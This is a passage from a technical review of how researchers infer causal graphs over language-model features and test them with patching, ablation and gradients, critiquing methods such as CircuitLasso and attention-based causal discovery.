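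Conditioning on the corpus label removes the false dependence in the example of code and legal text. But a corpus of web pages itself mixes genres, topics and languages, and each further division leaves fewer samples in each group. No group in Guo and colleagues' held-out evaluation data had more than eleven prompts.

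## What have such methods recovered from language models and other known circuits?

Only a handful of studies have inferred graphs from activations recorded inside a language model. Most of these graphs either lie within one layer or connect the tokens of a text, so their edges can't represent one internal feature influencing another. CircuitLasso, a regression method, connects components in different layers. In tests on transformers with known circuits, it found about 40% of the true connections on average, compared with about 49% for the better of two patching-based methods.

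### Dependence graphs within one layer

Two studies have estimated dependence graphs over SAE features, both by regressing each feature on others with an L1 penalty. In the forum post on Gemma 2 27B, the author regressed each feature on only the candidate features most strongly correlated with it, and connected two features if each helped to predict the other. The author repeated this on 30 random samples of text, each time also running it on a copy of the data with every feature's values shuffled separately.

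| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

An edge that appears only once is very weak evidence, since shuffled data produce almost as many such edges. The 57,047 edges that recur have an estimated false discovery rate of 3.5% (1,981 divided by 57,047).

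Shuffling removes every relation between features, so this rate shows that most of the recurring edges aren't coincidences between unrelated features. It doesn't show that the connected features stay dependent given all the others. For example, if two features both respond to cooking and the regression only partly accounts for the topic, their edge would recur in the real data and vanish from the shuffled data, even if the two features were independent given the topic.

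The 302 most stable edges join 227 features. The largest connected group has 98 features and mixes several themes. Some of the smaller groups are easier to interpret. One has nine features for possessive pronouns and their context, and another has seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Most of the smallest groups are near-duplicates with similar decoder directions. These could easily result from feature splitting, in which case they reflect how the dictionary divides concepts more than what the model does with them.

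*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* reports graphs that are also stable under resampling and divide into modules. Decoder direction similarity and raw activation correlations do not explain these graphs well, which suggests that conditioning on other features changes the result.

Neither study claims that its edges are causal. Features that an SAE computes in parallel can't influence one another, so an edge between them must have another explanation, such as a shared cause or a concept split across several features. The graphs could still help researchers search for arrows between layers, because they identify near-duplicate features that researchers might want to merge first.

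### A causal graph scored by its own equations

Meherab and colleagues do claim to recover causal structure. For each of three question-answering datasets, they used 300 prompts to train a separate SAE with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. Exactly 13 features are active on each prompt. From each SAE, they kept the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear equation for each one,

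predicted cⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢ × Wᵢⱼ,

where cᵢ is the value of feature i and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from i to j. The fit penalises loops and nonzero strengths. The three resulting graphs, one per dataset, have between 226 and 260 arrows.

To evaluate the graphs, they calculate a "Causal Fidelity Score". They take 20 features with many outgoing arrows, set each to zero, and measure how much the predicted values change for the features it points to. They divide this by the same quantity for a randomly chosen feature, cap each ratio at 10, and average the ratios. The average score is 5.65, compared with 1.03 for randomly chosen features.

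The predicted values come from the fitted equations, not from running GPT-2, so setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by exactly cᵢ × Wᵢⱼ. If cᵢ is 2 and Wᵢⱼ is 0.3, the prediction changes by 0.6, whether or not anything in GPT-2 connects the two features. A high score therefore means only that some features have larger fitted effects than others. Reversing every arrow would probably produce a high score too, because some features would still have many more outgoing arrows than others.

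Much of the score may come from random features that have no outgoing arrows. Their effect is zero, which usually pushes the ratio to the limit of 10. Suppose half the random features have no outgoing arrows, and the other half have exactly the same effect as the features they are paired with. The score would then be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the limit for this reason and conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound. But they also suggest choosing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows, which could easily reduce the score.

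Two other details are reasons for caution. The random baseline has the same mean (1.032) and standard deviation (0.034) on all three datasets, which would be very unlikely if it came from three different graphs. Also, the prompts from LogiQA, the highest-scoring dataset, contain almost no words, because the dataset stores its passages in separate fields. If GPT-2 received only those prompts, there was very little reasoning for the graph to describe.

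A real test would set a feature's value inside GPT-2 and rerun the rest of the model. That could show which features affect later layers or the output, but it couldn't confirm any arrow in these graphs, because all the features in each graph come from the same layer.

Features can also be ordered by token position. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) presents a method that learns time-delayed relations between concepts in a sequence and constraints between concepts at the same moment. The method is designed to handle thousands of concepts, whereas earlier methods with comparable guarantees typically handled dozens or hundreds. But when a model reads a fixed text, a feature at one position can affect later positions only in higher layers. A time-delayed arrow between two features in the same layer would therefore describe how concepts follow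 one another in text, not an influence inside the forward pass.

### Graphs over the tokens of a text

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) uses constraint-based discovery, but its variables are the tokens of a single text.

An attention head computes a weighted average, Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V contains the vectors being averaged, called values. In a linear structural causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of noise terms, and each weight is the total effect of a noise term along all routes through the graph. Rohekar and colleagues treat the values as the noise terms and the attention weights as the total effects. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix of the outputs is AAᵀ. A discovery algorithm that, like FCI, allows for hidden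 common causes then uses partial correlations computed from this matrix. One text is enough to produce a graph because the covariances are computed from the attention matrix instead of estimated from a sample.

They justify the assumption of uncorrelated values by the central limit theorem. This is unconvincing because the theorem concerns the distribution of sums of many terms and doesn't imply that the values of neighbouring words are uncorrelated.

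Their main theorem assumes that a structural causal model produced each training text, and it concerns that model's graph, which is meant to describe the process behind the text. In one application, the tokens are films that a person has watched, and the hidden causes include the person's intentions.

To check the method, they used each graph to choose a small set of tokens that should account for the model's output, then masked or removed those tokens. For film reviews of 60 tokens, the sets averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods based on raw attention weights. On film recommendations, their sets were smaller than those from the simpler attention method in about 25% of sessions and larger in 10%. These interventions on the input suggest that the graph helps find influential words, but they measure only how words affect the output and don't test the arrows between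 words.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to GPT models trained on records of Othello and chess games, where each token is a move. The models can attend only to earlier moves, so the causal order is known. The paper obtains the total effects by dividing each row of the attention matrix by the token's attention to itself.

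A three-token example shows why the result can't be a graph of the model's own computation. Suppose token 2 gives one third of its attention to token 1 and two thirds to itself, while token 3 gives 12.5% to token 1, 25% to token 2 and 62.5% to itself. Dividing each weight by the token's attention to itself gives total effects of 0.5 from token 1 to token 2, 0.4 from token 2 to token 3, and 0.2 from token 1 to token 3. Since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the route through token 2 accounts for the whole effect of token 1 on token 3. The inferred graph is therefore the chain 1 → 2 → 3, with no arrow from 1 to 3. Omitting that arrow misdescribes the attention head, which reads token 1 directly when it computes its output for token 3, though the omission could be correct for the game.

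In one Othello game, the graph matches the rules. It has an arrow between Black's first and second moves, and the second was possible only because the first had flipped a particular disc. It has no arrow between Black's first move and White's first move, which didn't depend on it.

In the larger experiments, Rohekar and colleagues give each whole graph a confidence score, which is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values above the significance threshold minus the entropy of those below it. They use this score because p-values should be spread evenly when two tokens are independent and lie close to zero when they are dependent. For each game, they tested the models on 1,000 sequences of random legal moves that look quite different from the games in the training data. The models were more likely to produce a legal next move when the score was high. For Othello sequences of 15 to 22 moves, the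 difference in score between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant when they used all the conditional tests, but with pairwise tests alone it was significant only at length 20.

They also removed attention heads from the last layer. Removing the lowest-scoring heads reduced legal-move accuracy less than removing the highest-scoring ones. This intervention on the model suggests that the score identifies important heads. It doesn't show that any particular arrow is correct, because low-scoring heads might matter less for some other reason, such as spreading their attention too widely. The rules of Othello determine which earlier moves made a given move legal, so researchers could check individual arrows against the rules across many games.

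### Comparing an inferred circuit with a known one

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso. The method predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, again with an L1 penalty, and infers the arrows from the coefficients that remain nonzero. The order of computation fixes the direction of every arrow in advance.

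The method was tested on InterpBench, a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits. The tests covered the 16 main synthetic tasks and a version of the name-completion task about Mary and John. The error measure is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges a researcher would have to add, delete or reverse to obtain the true circuit.

The comparison methods were edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and a more accurate version, EAP-ig. Across the 17 tasks, CircuitLasso had an average error of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. It took an average of 16 seconds per task, compared with 49 for EAP-ig and 34 for EAP. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the error to 2.84 edges but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

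Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as the patching methods. That conclusion is fair, but the errors look small partly because the circuits are small. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 53 edges in total, so predicting no edges in any of them would give an average error of 3.31.

| Method | Missed edges per circuit | Extra edges per circuit | Total error | Average share of true edges found |
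|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.34 | 40% |
| EAP-ig | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 | 49% |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 | 30% |
| Empty graph | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 | 0% |

CircuitLasso improves on the empty graph by about one edge per circuit. Missed edges account for 81% of its errors. It found no true edges in four of the 16 circuits. Nine of the circuits have only two edges. CircuitLasso found one of the two edges in seven of these circuits, while EAP-ig found one in each of the nine.

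The methods make many more errors on the name-completion task. Calculating from the averages with and without this task gives about 16 errors for CircuitLasso, 16 for EAP-ig and 12 for EAP. One task isn't enough to rank the methods, but plain EAP may have an advantage on this task that doesn't appear on the synthetic circuits.

Yin and colleagues argue that extra edges are generally a bigger problem than missed ones, but missed edges are worse for a researcher who wants a shortlist of connections to patch. Patching can eliminate a false edge, but it won't recover a connection that isn't on the list. A weaker penalty would probably suit this researcher better, because it would keep more of the true edges, though also more false ones.

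The speed advantage matters little here, since it saves about half a minute per task. It could matter more for SAE features, which have far more possible connections.

The test may also make the connections easier to find than in ordinary text. Patching methods need a normal and a corrupted version of each prompt, and CircuitLasso pools the activations from both. If the corruption changes something relevant to the task, the important components will vary more than they would across random web pages. InterpBench tests connections between components such as attention heads and MLPs, so its results don't show how accurate the method is for SAE features.

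Yin and colleagues call the result of their regression a "dependency skeleton" and warn against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects. Some theorems show that a linear regression of this kind recovers the true causal graph, given causal sufficiency, suitable noise and correctly specified linear equations, but Yin and colleagues do not rely on them. In a transformer, the residual stream and the SAE's error term carry influences that the graph omits. The activations are also deterministic, so what the regression leaves unexplained is the error of a linear approximation, not independent noise.

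They also call the skeleton conservative because the L1 penalty removes weak dependences, whether these come from omitted causes or from real but small effects. But the penalty doesn't remove strong false dependences, such as those a shared topic can produce.

### A false link between SAE features

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a linguistics dataset, each labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. They regressed the 32,768 SAE features in each layer on those in the layer before, then traced the strongest connections backwards from the features that best predicted the label.

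Some of the connections are plausible. For example, a chain of features for words ending in "-self" runs from layer 8 to layer 12. A test of the last feature's label used the sentence "He said that himself was hungry". The feature was active on "himself", and its activation fell to zero when that word was replaced with "him" or "he".

However, the graph also connects a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 feature for "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and say it arises because the two concepts often appear in the same sentence.

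Averaging each feature over all the tokens in a sentence probably contributed, because it discards word order. In the sentence about "himself", the "-self" feature is active at an earlier position than "hungry", so "hungry" cannot have influenced it. After averaging, each feature has one value per sentence, and the regression can detect only that the two features tend to occur together. Keeping the positions separate would rule out an influence of "hungry" on "-self" in such sentences.

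Another arrow runs from a layer-8 feature for eating to a layer-9 feature for hunger. Yin and colleagues describe it as apparently anti-causal, since people usually feel hungry before they eat. But the arrow is about causation inside the model, and a model could reasonably use the word "eat" to activate a feature related to hunger. Patching the layer-8 feature would help to test whether this model does so.

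They tested the features in their circuits by ablating features in GPT-2 small. The circuits scored about as well on explanatory faithfulness as those from the method of Marks and colleagues, which selects features by their estimated effects. To test the arrows, they instead set coefficients to zero in the regression and recalculated its prediction. Like the Causal Fidelity Score, this shows which coefficients matter to the fitted equations, but not whether the language model uses the connections.

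In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues also start from recorded activations and then intervene on the model. They group SAE features that are active together across a few prompts. Some groups correspond to concepts, such as particular countries, and others to relations, such as "capital city". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced answers that fitted the amplified concept or relation. Combining a concept with a relation changed both parts of the answer. This is good evidence that the groups influence the output, but it doesn't show which features within a group influence which others.

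### A microprocessor and simulated neurons

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer connections from recorded activity, and some have tested their methods on systems with known wiring. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which has 3,510 transistors whose connections are all known. They recorded its activity while it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

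One of the methods they tried was Granger causality, which predicts a region's activity from its own past and draws an arrow from a second region to the first if adding the second region's past improves the prediction. They applied it to the average activity of five regions of the chip, taking the other regions into account.

The method correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But for Donkey Kong it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

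The chip is deterministic, the simulation provides about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and the method had the correct order of events. It still inferred false arrows and missed real ones. Averaging over whole regions may have contributed, and so may the narrow range of behaviour, since the chip was only starting the games.

Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while removing any of 1,565 had no effect. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one game happened to use, so they are not specialised for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Interventions on a system with known wiring can therefore also be misleading if they cover only a few behaviours.

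Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete studied recurrent networks, in which neurons form loops and can strongly affect one another's activity. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) summarises their finding that inference typically produces too many connections when the variables are strongly correlated. This happens even when the researcher records every neuron, so hidden common causes can't be the whole explanation. The extra connections appear when the statistical model doesn't match the process that generated the data, because the model then fails to account fully for indirect correlations. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), more data doesn't help.

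A single forward pass has no loops, so this result doesn't apply directly to a transformer. But the same two conditions hold when a researcher fits a linear regression to SAE features: many features are strongly correlated, and the model's computation isn't linear. Recording a complete dictionary would not remove this source of false edges.

Das and Fiete's remedy is to suppress the network's activity briefly with a simple input and record the activity just afterwards, when it is far from its usual pattern. This is much easier than manipulating neurons one by one. Something similar might work for a language model. A researcher could make a few broad changes to an early layer, record the later features, and add the recordings to the ordinary data. This would require far fewer interventions than patching every feature.

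Recovering the wiring can also work very well. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* describes a method that fits a statistical model of when each neuron fires, given the activity of the others. On a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons, it classified connections with an error rate below 1% under ideal conditions, and the rate stayed low in several less ideal cases. Such a network has about a million possible connections, so if the rate covers all of them, 1% would mean about 10,000 errors. The result is still far better than those for the microprocessor or InterpBench.

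The difference may depend largely on how well the statistical model fits the system. Researchers can also give each simulated neuron its own random input, which helps separate its influence from that of its neighbours, but features in a forward pass have no such inputs.

### PC and FCI on internal features

None of these studies runs PC or FCI on the internal features of a language model. A search found no study that does so and then checks the arrows by intervention, though one may exist.

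*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies FCI to trained models, but not to their internal activations. The variables are the model's prediction and interpretable features of its input. For a model that rates film reviews, these features might include whether a review mentions the acting and whether it contains a joke. The method gives FCI the background knowledge that the prediction can't cause the other variables. The edges then show which features cause the prediction, which might, and which don't. A researcher could adapt this to SAE features by replacing the input features with SAE feature activations and adding the layer order as further background knowledge.

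Interpretability researchers already use a procedure that resembles PC, called Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and others introduced in 2023. ACDC starts with a model's computation graph and removes edges one at a time, which Yin and colleagues compare to PC's pruning. The main difference is that PC removes an edge after finding an independence in recorded data, while ACDC removes an edge after an intervention shows that it has little effect on the output.

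Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* proposes running PC on the activations of attention heads and MLPs, comparing the result with a known circuit, and checking it by activation patching. The design is sensible, but the PC script is only a placeholder. The website does describe a script for NOTEARS, a continuous-optimisation method, and presents any graph from that script as a hypothesis to test.

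The proposed settings would make PC a weak test. The planned command uses 40 prompts and a significance level of 1%, so PC would delete every edge with a correlation below about 0.4 in its first round. The website's threshold for a sign that observational discovery has recovered the circuit is fewer than five errors, and an empty graph would meet it on 13 of the 16 synthetic circuits in InterpBench.

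## Does the graph tell us which feature causes an output?

Even a correct feature graph shows only which features can influence an output, such as a particular answer. To explain the output, researchers also need to know how much it would change if a feature changed. Recorded activations can be badly misleading about this because the prompt affects both the feature and the output.

Suppose half the prompts in a corpus are about cooking. Feature A is active in 90% of the cooking prompts and 10% of the others. A certain answer appears in 80% of the cooking prompts and 20% of the others, and A has no effect on it. In 1,000 prompts, we would expect the answer this often:

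| | A active | A inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 360 of 450 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Other topics | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| All prompts | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

The answer is 48 percentage points more common when A is active. This difference disappears when we compare prompts on the same topic, so the topic produces all of it.

### Adjusting for the topic

Judea Pearl's back-door formula turns that comparison into an estimate of what would happen if we set A ourselves:

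P(answer | do(A := a)) = Σ P(answer | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

Z is the set of variables we adjust for, here the topic, and the sum runs over its values. The formula weights each topic by how common it is in the whole corpus, while the raw figure of 74% weights it by how common it is among prompts where A is active. Whether we set A on or off, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the estimated effect is zero.

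The formula is correct if Z contains no effects of A and blocks every path between A and the answer that starts with an arrow into A. Checking this requires a causal graph. Suppose the rows of the table instead recorded a later-layer feature through which A influenced the answer. The counts could be the same, but the full 48 points would now be A's effect, and adjusting would wrongly remove it. Layer order prevents this particular mistake because it shows which features could be effects of A.

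If the graph is correct and causally sufficient, A's parents always meet both conditions, so observational data can in principle identify the effect. But the formula also requires prompts in which A varies while Z stays the same. In the table, only 50 cooking prompts have A inactive and 50 non-cooking prompts have it active, and the adjusted estimate depends heavily on those 100. If A were active in every cooking prompt and no others, those cells would be empty and the formula could not be used to estimate the effect.

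In a forward pass, A's parents determine A, so adjusting for them always leaves empty cells. We could instead adjust for everything else in A's layer, at every token position. The prompt could then affect the answer only through A or the values we hold fixed. But no two natural prompts are likely to match on all those values, so again A would never vary. In practice, researchers can adjust only for a summary such as topic, language and length, which lets A vary but may leave some confounding.

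Prompt templates help less here than they do with independence tests. A researcher who chooses one word of the prompt at random can estimate its effect on the answer without adjustment. But many features respond to the word, and each of them is confounded with the others.

### What recorded activations can't determine

Guo and colleagues prove a general result about this problem. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are equal on every recorded prompt, and the output always equals their shared value. The model might compute the output from only the first coordinate or only the second, and no statistic computed from the recordings can distinguish these cases. Adding 1 to only the first coordinate would distinguish them, because the output would rise by 1 in the first case and stay the same in the second.

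More generally, let F be the function from activations to the output, and let x₀ be one of the recorded activations. We can replace F(x) with

F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀),

where ζ is a vector at right angles to every difference between recorded activations. The extra term is zero on all the recordings, so the new function fits them equally well. But it changes the predicted effect of an edit u by ζ · u. If u points even partly outside the directions in which the recorded activations differ, we can choose ζ to make the predicted effect any number, positive or negative.

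This applies to correlations, independence tests and back-door estimates. Anyone with the model's weights can still find the effect by computing the gradient of F, which gives F's rate of change in every direction.

Guo and colleagues then compared the two kinds of evidence in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, completing names and subtracting two-digit numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. They predicted the effect of editing each feature in two ways. First, they used a linear probe, regressing the output on the feature's score at the last token. Second, they multiplied the edit by the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

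They then ablated single features. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. They also pushed activations a small distance along the features with the largest probe coefficients. The gradient predictions were almost exact, while the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

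The probe does worse than a coin toss partly because it reads only the last token, where many features that affect the answer are never active. For those features it predicts no change, which counts as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall. The main probe also used one feature at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well a back-door estimate from a good graph would do.

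The small size of the prompt groups also matters. Each group has at most eleven prompts, so its recorded activations can differ in at most ten directions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those directions. Larger groups would cover more of them.

The two methods also select different features. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an observational importance score ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but in every combination of model and task, the features they chose by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than those they chose by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient.

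Gradients are reliable only for fairly small edits. The gradient prediction was badly wrong for most features when the edit was five times a feature's maximum activation, the size that Mueller and colleagues used to test whether SAE features control single concepts.

### Patching, ablation and causal scrubbing

An intervention removes confounding because the researcher, not the prompt, sets the feature. When we rerun a prompt with A changed, the topic and everything the model computed before A stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the edit. Interventions don't need causal sufficiency to support that conclusion, as independence tests do, but they require other assumptions.

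Activation patching can run in two directions, with different results. Noising runs the model on a normal prompt and inserts a component's activation from a corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the activation from the normal one. Suppose the output is on only if components M and B are both on, and the corrupted prompt turns both off. Noising M turns the output off, so M looks essential. Denoising M changes nothing, because B is still off, so M looks irrelevant. If either component alone is enough to turn the output on, noising M changes nothing and denoising M turns the output on.

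Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

Y(all normal) − Y(only M normal) − Y(only M corrupted) + Y(all corrupted).

The interaction is 1 when both components are necessary and −1 when either alone is enough. It tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. On verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). In GPT-2 XL, on a task where the answer must be a later year than the one in the prompt, the correlation was 0.10. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, the head with the largest denoising effect (2.58) ranked twelfth by noising, with an effect of 0.29.

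Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository, so single patches may look more reliable on benchmarks with known circuits than they are in ordinary language models.

A patching result is also an average over the prompts and edits that the researcher chose, and this choice can greatly affect the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compares a network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version that kept half the units in one layer. Asiaee swapped some of those units' values with values from another image, and made the matching swaps in the original network. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is the single correct one, so a report of either needs to state the kind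 of edit.

Ablation measures how much the output relies on a feature's usual contribution. It assumes that the replacement value, often zero, sensibly represents the feature's absence, and self-repair can make the measured effect too small. Cho, Wu and colleagues studied features that are each tied to a single word, for which the expected effect is unusually clear, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). They set such features to zero in 208 layers across seven model-SAE combinations. In 178 of them, this significantly lowered the model's logit for the feature's word.

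The effect was less durable with LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, where the word returned to within twice its original rank 96 to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect this is because of how the SAEs were trained. Ablation can therefore show that a feature matters in one dictionary without showing that the corresponding feature in another would matter as much.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher specifies which properties of the prompt each activation carries, replaces each activation with its value on a random prompt that shares those properties, and checks whether the model performs as well as before. For the secretaries prompt, the hypothesis might be that the layer-10 feature affects the verb only by carrying whether the subject is plural. If so, the model should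 on average keep its preference for "have" when we replace the feature's value with its value on any other prompt with a plural subject, such as "The teachers behind the desk".

Causal scrubbing resembles an independence test that shuffles X among samples with similar values of Z, but it reruns the model after the shuffle. This keeps the influence of a shared topic from being counted as the influence of X.

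Passing the test is not always informative. The hypothesis that every detail of the prompt matters always passes, because the only permitted replacement is the original activation. It is like a complete graph, which fits any data. A wrong hypothesis can also pass if its errors cancel in the average.

### States the model never visits

All three methods can put the model into a state that no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives a patched activation of (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate has a natural value. They also measured such shifts in real models under three common methods, one of which only replaces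 activations with their SAE reconstructions.

A shift is harmless if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later computation. But it can also activate part of the network that ordinary prompts leave idle. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to illustrate this, with a unit that computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The unit is zero on every natural input from either of two classes. The class-B inputs were then shifted by the average difference between the classes, a common way to turn one concept into another. One edited activation was (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which gave the unit a value of 0.5. The network's decision changed to class A entirely because of this unit. An experimenter who saw the expected change could easily conclude that the edit had worked through the network's normal route.

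Making small edits and using values from similar real prompts both reduce the risk. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing each edit in several contexts, because an edit that appears harmless in one may change the output in another.

Researchers can also measure how unusual an edited activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, flags activations more than 2 units from the average. Its distance measure accounts for correlations between coordinates. This threshold is far too strict unless the software also adjusts for the number of coordinates, because ordinary normally distributed activations in 768 dimensions lie about 28 units from the average. Comparing edited activations with real ones from new prompts would give a better threshold.

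We can't answer the causal question without considering unnatural states. Changing one feature while keeping the rest of its layer the same usually produces a state that never occurs in real text, which is why the back-door formula had no suitable data. Editing the prompt keeps every activation natural but changes many features at once. If patching the feature and editing the prompt have similar effects on the output, the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

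### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal to set out what each level of evidence supports:

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Setting those activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits there change refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new prompts |
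| On one prompt where the model complied, a particular edit would have made it refuse | The edit would have caused refusal in that run | The edit would do the same on other prompts |

Claude Opus 4.5 compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them to check whether the claims went beyond their evidence. For 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper calls a patching result "the circuit", which suggests that no other circuit could perform the task.

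This figure measures how the claims are worded, not whether the findings are wrong. The scoring rules put words such as "encodes" and "represents" at the highest level, though many researchers use them to mean only that a probe can recover some information. Treating conventional phrases more leniently reduced the figure to 47%. The seven language models that scored the claims also agreed only moderately with each other.

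Counterfactual evidence is easier to get from a language model than from a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which is called patching. Joshi and colleagues are cautious about this evidence because patching alone doesn't specify how the model's underlying variables interact. Their caution seems most relevant to claims about concepts, since editing a feature labelled "honesty" may also change other things.

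### Using the graph to choose interventions

Interventions can replace some of the assumptions behind independence tests. For the chain A – C – D, the equivalence class contains three graphs that imply the same independences. Setting C changes only D if the graph is A → C → D, only A if it is A ← C ← D, and both if it is A ← C → D, so this one intervention identifies the graph.

In a transformer, the layer order already determines these directions, so interventions are more useful for edges that could come from a hidden common cause, such as FCI's A o→ C. A researcher can change A, hold any listed features between A and C at their original values, and see whether C changes. If C changes, A influences it. Otherwise, a hidden common cause is the most likely explanation, although effects through unlisted features could still cancel out.

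The size of the change also helps show how much of the association is causal. Suppose that, in another corpus, the answer were again 48 points more common when A was active, but switching A on and off in the same prompts changed the answer's frequency by only 10 points. The prompt would then account for most of the association, and the graph would need both an arrow from A to the answer and a two-headed arrow between them.

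Using a graph to choose which features to patch reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of possible arrows, because patching one feature shows how every later feature responds. Suppose independence tests cut the possible arrows between two layers of 8,192 features each from 67 million to 10,000, and the remaining arrows start from 500 of the earlier features. Each prompt then needs 500 runs instead of 8,192, about one-sixteenth as many.

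We can avoid more unnecessary ablations by using the recorded activations to choose prompts on which the feature is active. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so if a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, ablating it at randomly chosen positions would have no effect in 999 of every 1,000 cases on average.

Gradients are a strong alternative for explaining one output, because a single backward pass per prompt estimates the effect of every feature. CircuitLasso needs no backward pass and came close to patching methods on small known circuits. But Yin and colleagues fit its coefficients to recorded activations, so the non-identification result applies to those coefficients.

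Patching only the arrows in the graph also gives a biased picture of the rest. Asiaee describes a way to test suspicious cases more often without biasing the average. The method gives every possible test some chance of being selected, then weights each result by the test's probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the plan actually used. In Asiaee's experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for confirming that an explanation was accurate. In one case, it took 131 tests instead of 64 to confirm an explanation.

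To find out what the graph missed, a researcher should also patch some of the rejected pairs. If 1,000 randomly chosen rejected pairs show no response, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the rejected pairs are real arrows. Since there are 67 million rejected pairs, the graph could still have missed up to about 200,000 arrows.

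## When does a causal graph describe a mechanism?

A mechanism consists of parts, their organisation and the functions by which they produce a behaviour. An arrow in a feature graph means only that one feature makes some difference to another, so the graph would not fully describe a mechanism even if interventions confirmed every arrow and showed that none were missing.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model by a function for each variable and derives the arrows from those functions. An arrow runs from Y to X if, for at least one setting of the other variables, changing Y changes X. Many different functions therefore give the same arrows, so the arrows alone don't determine the functions.

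### Arrows, functions and algorithms

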